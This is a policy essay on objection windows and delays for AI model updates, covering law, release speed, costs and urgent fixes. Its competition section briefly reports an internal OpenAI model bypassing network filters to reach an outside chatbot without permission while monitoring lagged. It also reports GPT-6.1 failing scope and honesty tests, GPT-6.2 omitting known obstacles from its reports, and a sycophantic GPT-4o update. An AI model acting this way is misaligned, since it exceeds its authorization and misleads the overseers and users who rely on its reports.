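| Claude Fable 5 | US Commerce Department, after a report from Amazon researchers | Export controls | 19 days | A new classifier, which also blocks more harmless requests |
| GPT-5.6 | US officials | A request | 13 days | Selected partners got the model first |
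| Meta's AI training | noyb, then the Irish regulator | A request, with the GDPR behind it | 347 days | Clearer notices, an easier way to object, more filtering |
| TikTok Lite rewards | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Suspended after 2 days, then withdrawn for good | The scheme disappeared from the EU |

Public authorities have more power than users to stop a model. Anthropic shut down two models the day it received a government letter, regardless of what it thought of the evidence. A security agency can also act on secret information unavailable to users. However, it hears only from people it already deals with. Amazon's researchers could report a flaw to the government, but a pharmacist whose questions a classifier now blocks would not know whom to call. An agency concerned with cyberattacks also has little reason to count wrongly blocked questions as a harm.

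Complaints give a say to people whom official review leaves out, but their effect depends on how willing the regulator is to act. noyb's record shows how much that willingness varies. In May 2018 it complained about the legal basis on which Facebook and Instagram used personal data for advertising. The same Irish regulator announced its decision in January 2023, after other European regulators had overruled its draft, and the advertising had continued throughout. In 2024, under the same law, Meta paused within eight days.

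A statute could reduce this dependence by giving the regulator a deadline, such as ten working days, to decide whether a complaint justified a short delay. The regulator would have to publish its reasons either way, and complainants could then challenge a refusal in court. The regulator would also need staff who could test a model quickly, or it would reject most complaints just to meet the deadline.

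### The free speech objection

In the United States, any compulsory delay must also comply with the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts are most hostile to "prior restraint", where the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. The objection to delaying a model is that its developer decides what kinds of answers it produces, and users read its words and use them in their own writing. On this argument, a rule that keeps the model off the market until officials approve it silences both the developer and its users before anyone has done harm.

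A loose precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a panel of federal judges held in 1999 that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling is not binding. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes a commentator who wants lawyers to take up the question again after the events of June 2026 and expects the courts to settle it eventually.

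One reply is that much of a model isn't speech. The algorithms probably have First Amendment protection, as source code does, but the weights are numbers that no human reads. The model itself has no rights, though people who write with its help keep theirs. At an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The argument is fair for the weights but may not be enough, because people use them to produce text, and limiting the weights could suppress that text, much as seizing a press could silence a printer.

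A better reply is that speech is at stake, but the purpose of the delay matters. Courts are more tolerant of rules that are unrelated to the message, so a review of whether a model can break into computers is easier to defend than a review of how it discusses abortion. The same distinction would apply to an objection window created by statute. A delay imposed because an update had broken people's dictation should be fairly safe from legal challenge, but one imposed because the new version was politically too conservative, or not conservative enough, would probably be struck down.

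The Supreme Court has also set conditions under which a restraint might be lawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it overturned the conviction of a cinema owner who had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Under any such film censorship scheme, the Court held, the censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, any restraint before the court rules must be brief and of fixed length, and the court must decide promptly.

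These conditions fit a suspensive power fairly well. A 30-day objection window, after which the update goes ahead, already has a short and certain end. There would still need to be a route to court, and the regulator would have to be the one to use it. A statute could let the first 30 days run automatically and require a judge's approval for any extension. The Fable 5 directive had no end date and involved no judge, so it would have met none of the conditions if they applied to it. It is uncertain whether they do, since courts usually defer to the government on national security.

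The Constitution can still apply to a scheme that the government calls voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unfit for the young. The commission could not ban anything, but police officers followed up on its notices, and the Supreme Court struck down the practice as censorship by pressure. A developer that delayed an update at the government's request could make a similar argument if it showed that the request carried a threat.

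The company might prefer not to sue an administration whose goodwill it needs, and the commentator in thezvi's newsletter asks who else could. Users might, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court held that social media users could not sue officials for allegedly pressuring platforms into removing posts, because the users had not shown a close enough link between the officials' actions and their own losses. People who lost access to Fable 5 would have a more direct link, since the company named the government's directive as the reason.

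The commentator thinks that lawmakers could still regulate AI companies, instead of their models, if such a case succeeded, although some supporters of AI regulation worry that it would make all regulation impossible. A duty to answer objections, keep records or give 60 days' notice is easier to defend as a rule about how a company conducts its business. A law that forbids a developer to replace a model for 30 days poses a harder problem, because the developer may argue that the state is forcing it to keep publishing the old model's answers, which it no longer stands behind. Letting the developer attach a notice to those answers would weaken that argument. A window that the developer promised in its own contracts would avoid the constitutional question, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

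## Whether the delays fit the speed of model releases

An objection window could be lawful and still be unworkable, because developers replace their models so quickly. The case against delay rests on four premises:

1. Developers release updates faster than windows can close.
2. Delay is costly.
3. Rivals will not wait.
4. Some updates are urgent fixes.

If all four premises held, people would spend months arguing about a replacement that was about to be replaced, while using an older and sometimes dangerous model. The premise about urgent fixes is clearly true, but it justifies exempting those fixes rather than abolishing objection windows. Whether the other three hold depends on how long the window is and what it delays.

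### How often developers release models

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of what language models can do. GPT-4 topped this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Some of these changes mean little, because Epoch counts any rise in the score, even one within the margin of error.

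The industry as a whole takes seven weeks to produce a new leading model. An objection window would apply to one provider's updates, so how often that provider releases models matters more. The table uses Epoch's release dates up to May 2026 and the companies' own dates for later models. It leaves out smaller and specialised models.

| Anthropic's Opus models | Days since the previous one | OpenAI's main models | Days since the previous one |
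|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 73 | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7, 16 April | 70 | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 49 |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May | 42 | GPT-5.6, 9 July | 77 |
| Opus 5, 24 July | 57 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 56 |
| Opus 5.5, 22 September | 60 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 75 |

A 30-day window that opened with the previous model would have closed before the next release in all ten cases, a 60-day window in five, and a 90-day window in none. Anthropic has released its more powerful Fable models at a similar pace. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, 153 days after the release of Fable 5, and one other version came out in between.

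Suppose Anthropic had opened a 60-day objection window when it released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. The window would have closed on 22 September, the day Opus 5.5 launched, so someone who had spent two months testing Opus 5 would have been objecting to a model Anthropic had just surpassed. If Opus 5.5 then had to wait 60 days too, it would take effect on 21 November, and users would always be about one model behind.

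They would be behind only if the window kept the new model from everyone. A developer can offer a new model while keeping the old one available, so the window only needs to delay the steps that users can't refuse, such as retiring the old model, redirecting requests to the new one or changing the default. Anyone who wanted Opus 5 could then have used it on 24 July, and people who depended on Opus 4.8 could have kept it until the window closed. This makes the premise about speed much weaker, at least for new models. Keeping the old model available doesn't help with a safety classifier or a system prompt that applies to every request.

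A long window might let users skip a model. Anthropic could have dropped its plan to replace Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 and gone straight to Opus 5.5, which would have spared customers one migration. But customers would have tested Opus 5, so Anthropic would have had to open a new window for Opus 5.5.

### Windows that overlap

Providers change classifiers, prompts and tools more often than they release flagship models. If each material update opens its own objection window, the average number of windows open at once is the length of a window divided by the interval between updates. A 30-day window is open half the time if updates come every 60 days, and three windows are open at once if updates come every 10 days.

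A provider that made a material update every ten days, or about 36 a year, could arrange its 30-day windows in three ways.

| Arrangement | Windows in a year | Wait for each update | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: each window opens after the last one closes | 12 | 30 days for the first update, two years for the 36th | The queue never stops growing |
| Overlapping: each window opens when its update is ready | 36 | 30 days | Objectors must follow three updates at once |
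| Batched: one window a month for everything that is ready | 12 | 30 to 60 days | One bad change can hold up the others |

Separate month-long windows are unworkable when a provider releases an update every ten days. Overlapping windows work much better because they delay each update without making updates less frequent. The provider keeps developing the next version during the wait, and after the first month it still releases an update every ten days.

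Overlapping windows are difficult to manage because updates affect each other. With three windows open, the provider might end up adopting any of eight combinations of updates, and with five open, any of 32. A nurse who tested a new classifier on top of new weights has learned little if an objection then blocks the weights. In each notice, the provider should therefore list the other pending updates it assumes will be adopted. If one of those is blocked, the provider would rerun the tests that depended on it and extend the window by a few days.

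Batching changes makes it easier for objectors to keep up. A charity with one part-time policy officer could read 12 notices a year but probably not 36. Batches suit small changes that the provider can separate again if someone objects to one, while a new model or a retirement should have its own window. Preapproved changes would need neither a batch nor their own window, so a provider with good plans might have only a handful of windows a year.

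### What a day of delay costs

Whether a window is worth its delay depends on five quantities. Let *p* be the chance that an update will do serious harm that nobody has noticed, *q* the chance that the window catches it, and *H* the size of the harm. Let *w* be the days of delay and *c* the cost of each day. The window pays when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *w* × *c*

We can measure the harm in days of the update's benefit, so a harm of 100 days is as bad as going without the update for 100 days. The table uses invented probabilities to show how large the harm must be for a window to be worth the delay.

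| Update | *p* | *q* | Window | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction in a system prompt | 0.1% | 30% | 30 days | 100,000 days of benefit |
| Ordinary new version | 2% | 30% | 30 days | 5,000 |
| The same version, with a shorter window | 2% | 20% | 7 days | 1,750 |
| New version that did worse for one group in early tests | 20% | 50% | 30 days | 300 |
| Removal of a model that people use every day | 50% | 60% | 30 days | 100 |

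The hypothetical health classifier would save its provider $10,000 a day, so 5,000 days of benefit are worth $50 million and 300 days are worth $3 million. The inequality therefore supports a material-change test much more than a window for every update. If 98 updates in 100 are harmless, it is expensive to delay all 100 to find the other two.

*H* and *c* are easy to overestimate. *H* should include only the harm that the window prevents. OpenAI reversed its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, so a window would have spared users only those days of flattery. The loss from delay, *c*, falls towards zero if people who want the update can have it at once.

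The chance of catching a harm also grows more slowly as the window gets longer. Suppose people find half of the remaining problems every ten days, and *p* × *H* comes to 100 days of benefit. The first ten days prevent harm equal to 50 days of benefit, the next ten prevent 25, and the ten after that prevent 12.5. The fourth ten days prevent only about 6, which is less than the ten days of benefit lost to the delay. A 60-day window would still do more good than harm overall, but its second half would prevent 11 days' worth of harm while giving up 30 days of benefit. Nobody has measured how fast people find faults in a model update, so this example illustrates why a window should end but can't determine its exact length.

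The formula is seriously flawed because it adds up gains and losses to different people. If an update is worth a tenth of a cent a day to each of 1.2 billion users, delaying it for 30 days costs them $36 million. The 2,000 people who rely on the old model would each have to lose more than $18,000 to outweigh that, even if the harm were certain to occur and certain to be caught during the window. But if only those 2,000 wait, they forgo benefits worth $60 in total, and the provider pays about $17 per person to keep the old model running. Harm to a small group can therefore rarely justify delaying an update for everyone, and delaying it for that group alone is usually enough.

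Epoch AI's index gives another measure of how much progress a delay holds back. Its highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch, and an earlier post in Epoch's newsletter gives about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that pace, the highest score rises about 1.2 points in 30 days and 3.6 in 90. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4 points more than GPT-5.4, so a 30-day delay holds back roughly half the difference between those two models. Most people would hardly notice a gap that small, and Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5's score is more than nine points wide.

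Losing 3.6 points is more serious and would matter to a scientist who needed the best available model. But the index measures general ability, which is only part of an update's value. A new typeface wouldn't change the score, and an update that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice could be worth far more than its score suggests.

### Outside approval in software and mergers

Software companies have long disagreed about whether people outside a team should approve its changes. DORA, a research programme now at Google, surveys software professionals every year about how they work. Its researchers compared teams that needed approval from a manager or review board for every change, teams that needed it only for high-risk changes, teams that relied on peer review, and teams with no approval process.

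*Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reports that teams that needed outside approval for every change released changes less often, took longer to release them, and took longer to recover when something broke. Outside approval had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no correlation with performance. DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with a heavy formal approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers.

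These are correlations in what volunteers reported about their own teams. A company whose software keeps breaking may set up a review board for that reason, which would make boards look worse than they are. The surveys count a change as failed when the team has to repair it, for example after an outage. A hiring tool that began rejecting more applicants from one university would count as a success unless somebody complained. The outside approvers were mostly managers in the same company, who may have known little about the change and had nothing at stake in it.

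The DORA results are still good evidence against requiring someone to approve every update. An objection window is less demanding, because an update goes ahead unless somebody objects.

US merger review has worked in a similar way since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Companies that plan a large deal must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and then usually wait 30 days. If the agencies do nothing, the companies can complete the deal. The agencies can also end the wait early, or make a "second request" for documents, which stops the deal until 30 days after the companies supply them. They make second requests in about 2% to 3% of the deals reported in a typical year. These inquiries often last many months, and an agency that wants to block the deal permanently generally has to go to court.

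If the same share of updates drew a longer inquiry, a provider with 36 material updates a year would face about one such inquiry instead of 36 full reviews. The share could well be higher for AI, because anyone affected could start an inquiry, whereas only two agencies with limited staff can make a second request about a merger. A 30-day wait is also short compared with the months it takes to negotiate a merger, but it is about half of the two months that a model spends as the newest in its line. The design still carries over, with a short automatic wait that leads to a longer one only in the few cases that need it.

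### Competition between developers

Recent releases support the premise that rivals will not wait. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, shortly before its expected stock market listing. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*, the new models cost about 20% less than their predecessors. OpenAI responded eight days later with *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which promises better results with fewer output tokens, the units of text that developers pay for. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. By then, both companies had said that pacing development would make sense.

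Yet OpenAI had accepted three delays in the preceding months. Miranda (2026) reported in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* that the company stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks in August after finding security risks in Astra. The pause covered reinforcement learning on models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does.

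The second delay began on 20 September. An internal model trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog used a gap in the network's filters to consult an outside chatbot without permission. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) gives this timeline and puts the resulting pause at 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to look for further ways out and fixed the flaws they found.

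Only the third delay kept a model from the public. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Bloomberg quotes the company as saying that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade than OpenAI had planned. That is close to the delay a 30-day objection window would add.

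OpenAI lost some ground. By the time it released GPT-6.2, two Anthropic models had scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, though Anthropic ran the comparison. Even so, OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. Nobody can know what investors would have offered without the delay, but waiting a few weeks clearly did not ruin the company.

It is less clear whether the delay fixed the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety report as saying that the 6.2 models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. Nobody outside the company had the authority to ask why GPT-6.2 was good enough to release when GPT-6.1 was not.

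The developer chose all three delays for safety reasons, and none was a response to an objection from an affected group. They show that a leading developer can withstand a delay, but not that it would choose one for the sake of users. A model that breaks into other people's computers threatens the whole company, while a model that fails 2,000 people with impaired speech does it very little harm. Competition is a better argument against relying on voluntary windows than against windows in general. If a law imposed the same wait on every provider in a market, no provider would fall behind another by obeying it.

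Such a law would still not bind providers abroad or people who run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A 30-day window that kept a closed model from everyone would use up a quarter of that lead, and a 90-day window three-quarters. The four-month figure is a rough estimate. Epoch also measures the lead as 8 index points, which would take more than six months to gain at the usual pace.

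An objection window that delayed only the old model's retirement would not use up any of a company's lead over its competitors, because the company could offer new customers its new model on the first day. It would have to run both models on scarce chips, but that would hurt it much less than having nothing new to sell.

### Urgent fixes and good cause

Some updates should not wait. If someone discovers a way to make a chatbot give instructions for a nerve agent, a 30-day objection window on the fix would give attackers 30 days to use it. US rulemaking has an exemption that covers urgent cases. An agency can skip notice and comment if it finds "good cause" to believe the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and it must publish its reasons with the rule.

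Each of the three grounds has a counterpart in AI. Comment is impracticable when the harm would occur before the comment period ended, as with the nerve agent. It is unnecessary for a trivial change, such as a spelling correction. It is contrary to the public interest when the notice would do harm. For example, announcing price controls a month ahead would encourage sellers to raise their prices first. If a provider gave the same notice of a fix, it would show attackers where the flaw is.

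Agencies often use the good-cause exemption. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined rules from 2003 to 2010 in *Federal Rulemaking* (2012). Agencies issued about 35% of major rules, the ones with the largest economic effects, and about 44% of the others without publishing an advance proposal. In GAO's sample, they cited good cause for 77% of the major rules issued this way. The figures show that a single exemption can cover more than a quarter of major rules, but they don't measure abuse, because some of these rules responded to real emergencies or left the agency no choice.

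A common compromise is to let the rule take effect at once and take comments afterwards, but GAO found that agencies often don't follow up on the comments. Its sample included 123 major rules issued without advance notice. Agencies asked for comments on 77 of them, and for 26 of those 77 they neither answered the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. When agencies did respond, they often improved the rule.

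If an AI provider skipped the objection window as often as agencies skipped advance notice for major rules, it would skip it for about 13 of its 36 material updates in a year. At the agencies' rates, it would then ask for comments on eight of those 13 and answer the comments on five, leaving eight with no public answer. The comparison is loose because agencies make rules for many reasons that have no parallel in AI, but a provider would have at least as much incentive to avoid giving notice and answering comments.

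Three past updates show how a rule of "fix first, review afterwards" might apply to AI:

- OpenAI's reversal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 would pass easily. People had used the earlier version until a few days before, so restoring it surprised nobody, and waiting would have prolonged the harm.
- Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 would pass too, because it blocked a known way around the safeguards. But the model was offline for 19 days, and the company could have heard from programmers during at least some of that time without delaying anything.
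- OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 would fail. The company might have argued that some users had become too attached to the model, but it gave 15 days' notice, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

The exemption could leave the rule with little effect because almost any update has some connection with safety. A stricter filter prevents misuse, a looser one stops users from turning to products with weaker safeguards, and a newer model usually does better on safety tests than the one it replaces. A provider could also combine one urgent fix with ten unrelated changes and claim the exemption for the whole update.

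Exempting only the fix would stop this where the provider can separate it from other changes. For example, the provider can ship a new classifier today and leave a change to the chatbot's tone for the next window. Changes to the weights are harder to separate, because training a model to refuse one kind of request may alter its answers to many others. A provider that finds a danger in the weights should therefore put a filter in front of the model or go back to an earlier version, and put the retrained model through an objection window. New weights should get the exemption only if neither measure would work.

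A reviewer could also test a claimed emergency by asking when the provider first learned of the danger. If the provider had known for six weeks, it had time for a 30-day window. US courts have similarly generally refused to accept an emergency that an agency created through its own delay.

A fix can be urgent without anyone knowing it. While testing its defences in September, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Software that relied on Brotli stayed open to attack for months after the fix was written. An objection window could similarly delay a routine model update that fixes a danger nobody has recognised.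 The provider should be able to declare a pending update urgent as soon as it learns of a danger, and small technical corrections should rarely be subject to a window at all.

Letting an urgent fix lapse after 30 days if the provider skips the later review would put strong pressure on a provider that exaggerated the danger. But if the danger was real and the provider simply missed the deadline, the lapse would reopen the vulnerability on a date attackers could know in advance. A safer rule would keep the fix in place but require the reviewer's advance approval for any further use of the exemption until the provider had answered the objections. Fines could add further pressure.

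### Answering objections from a billion users

Even a short window fails if nobody reads the objections. How many people object depends mostly on how easy it is to do so. If the hypothetical chatbot's 1.2 billion weekly users complained at the ordinary rate assumed earlier, 2 complaints a day for every 10,000 users, they would send 7.2 million in 30 days, ten times the number of comments on the US air-quality standard. If they instead had to comment on a proposal, as Facebook users did in 2012, and the same share did so as on Facebook, they would send about 24,000.

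At five minutes each, 7.2 million complaints would take 600,000 hours to read, or a month's work for 4,000 people. The 24,000 comments would take 2,000 hours, or a month's work for 13 people. A provider could afford a team of 13 for every window, but could never afford 4,000. An objection form should therefore ask for a reason and, if there is one, a prompt that failed, while the thumbs-down button keeps its current purpose.

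Software can translate comments, group them by argument, and rerun the attached prompts. If 24,000 comments contained only 300 distinct arguments, and each argument took four hours to investigate and answer, eight people could finish in a month.

Grouping works best for common arguments. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 people who rely on a retired model send in objections, and the easy form brings in 7.2 million complaints in all. The software might file all 20 under "prefers the old version", together with thousands of complaints from people who dislike the new one's tone. Reading a random sample would not reliably reveal the mistake. Someone would have to read about a million complaints, or 14% of the total, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the 20.

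Letting the objectors check the sorting would be cheaper. Each could receive a one-sentence summary of the argument the provider intends to answer, with a button to mark the summary as wrong. If most of those 20 people pressed it, a person would read their objections. Organisations could also submit their members' objections as a single group, so the software would not need to group them.

The provider should not be the only one to run such software. Caputo suggests that courts and the public could use AI to examine agencies' reasoning. Similarly, the outside reviewer of a model update could use a different company's model to search the original comments for arguments that the provider's summary left out.

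Neither model should decide which objections are significant enough to delay an update. That decision means weighing a nurse's blocked questions against an attacker's blocked instructions, and a person has to be responsible for it. If each of 300 arguments takes an hour to review, two reviewers would need a month. Handling three such windows at once would take six reviewers.
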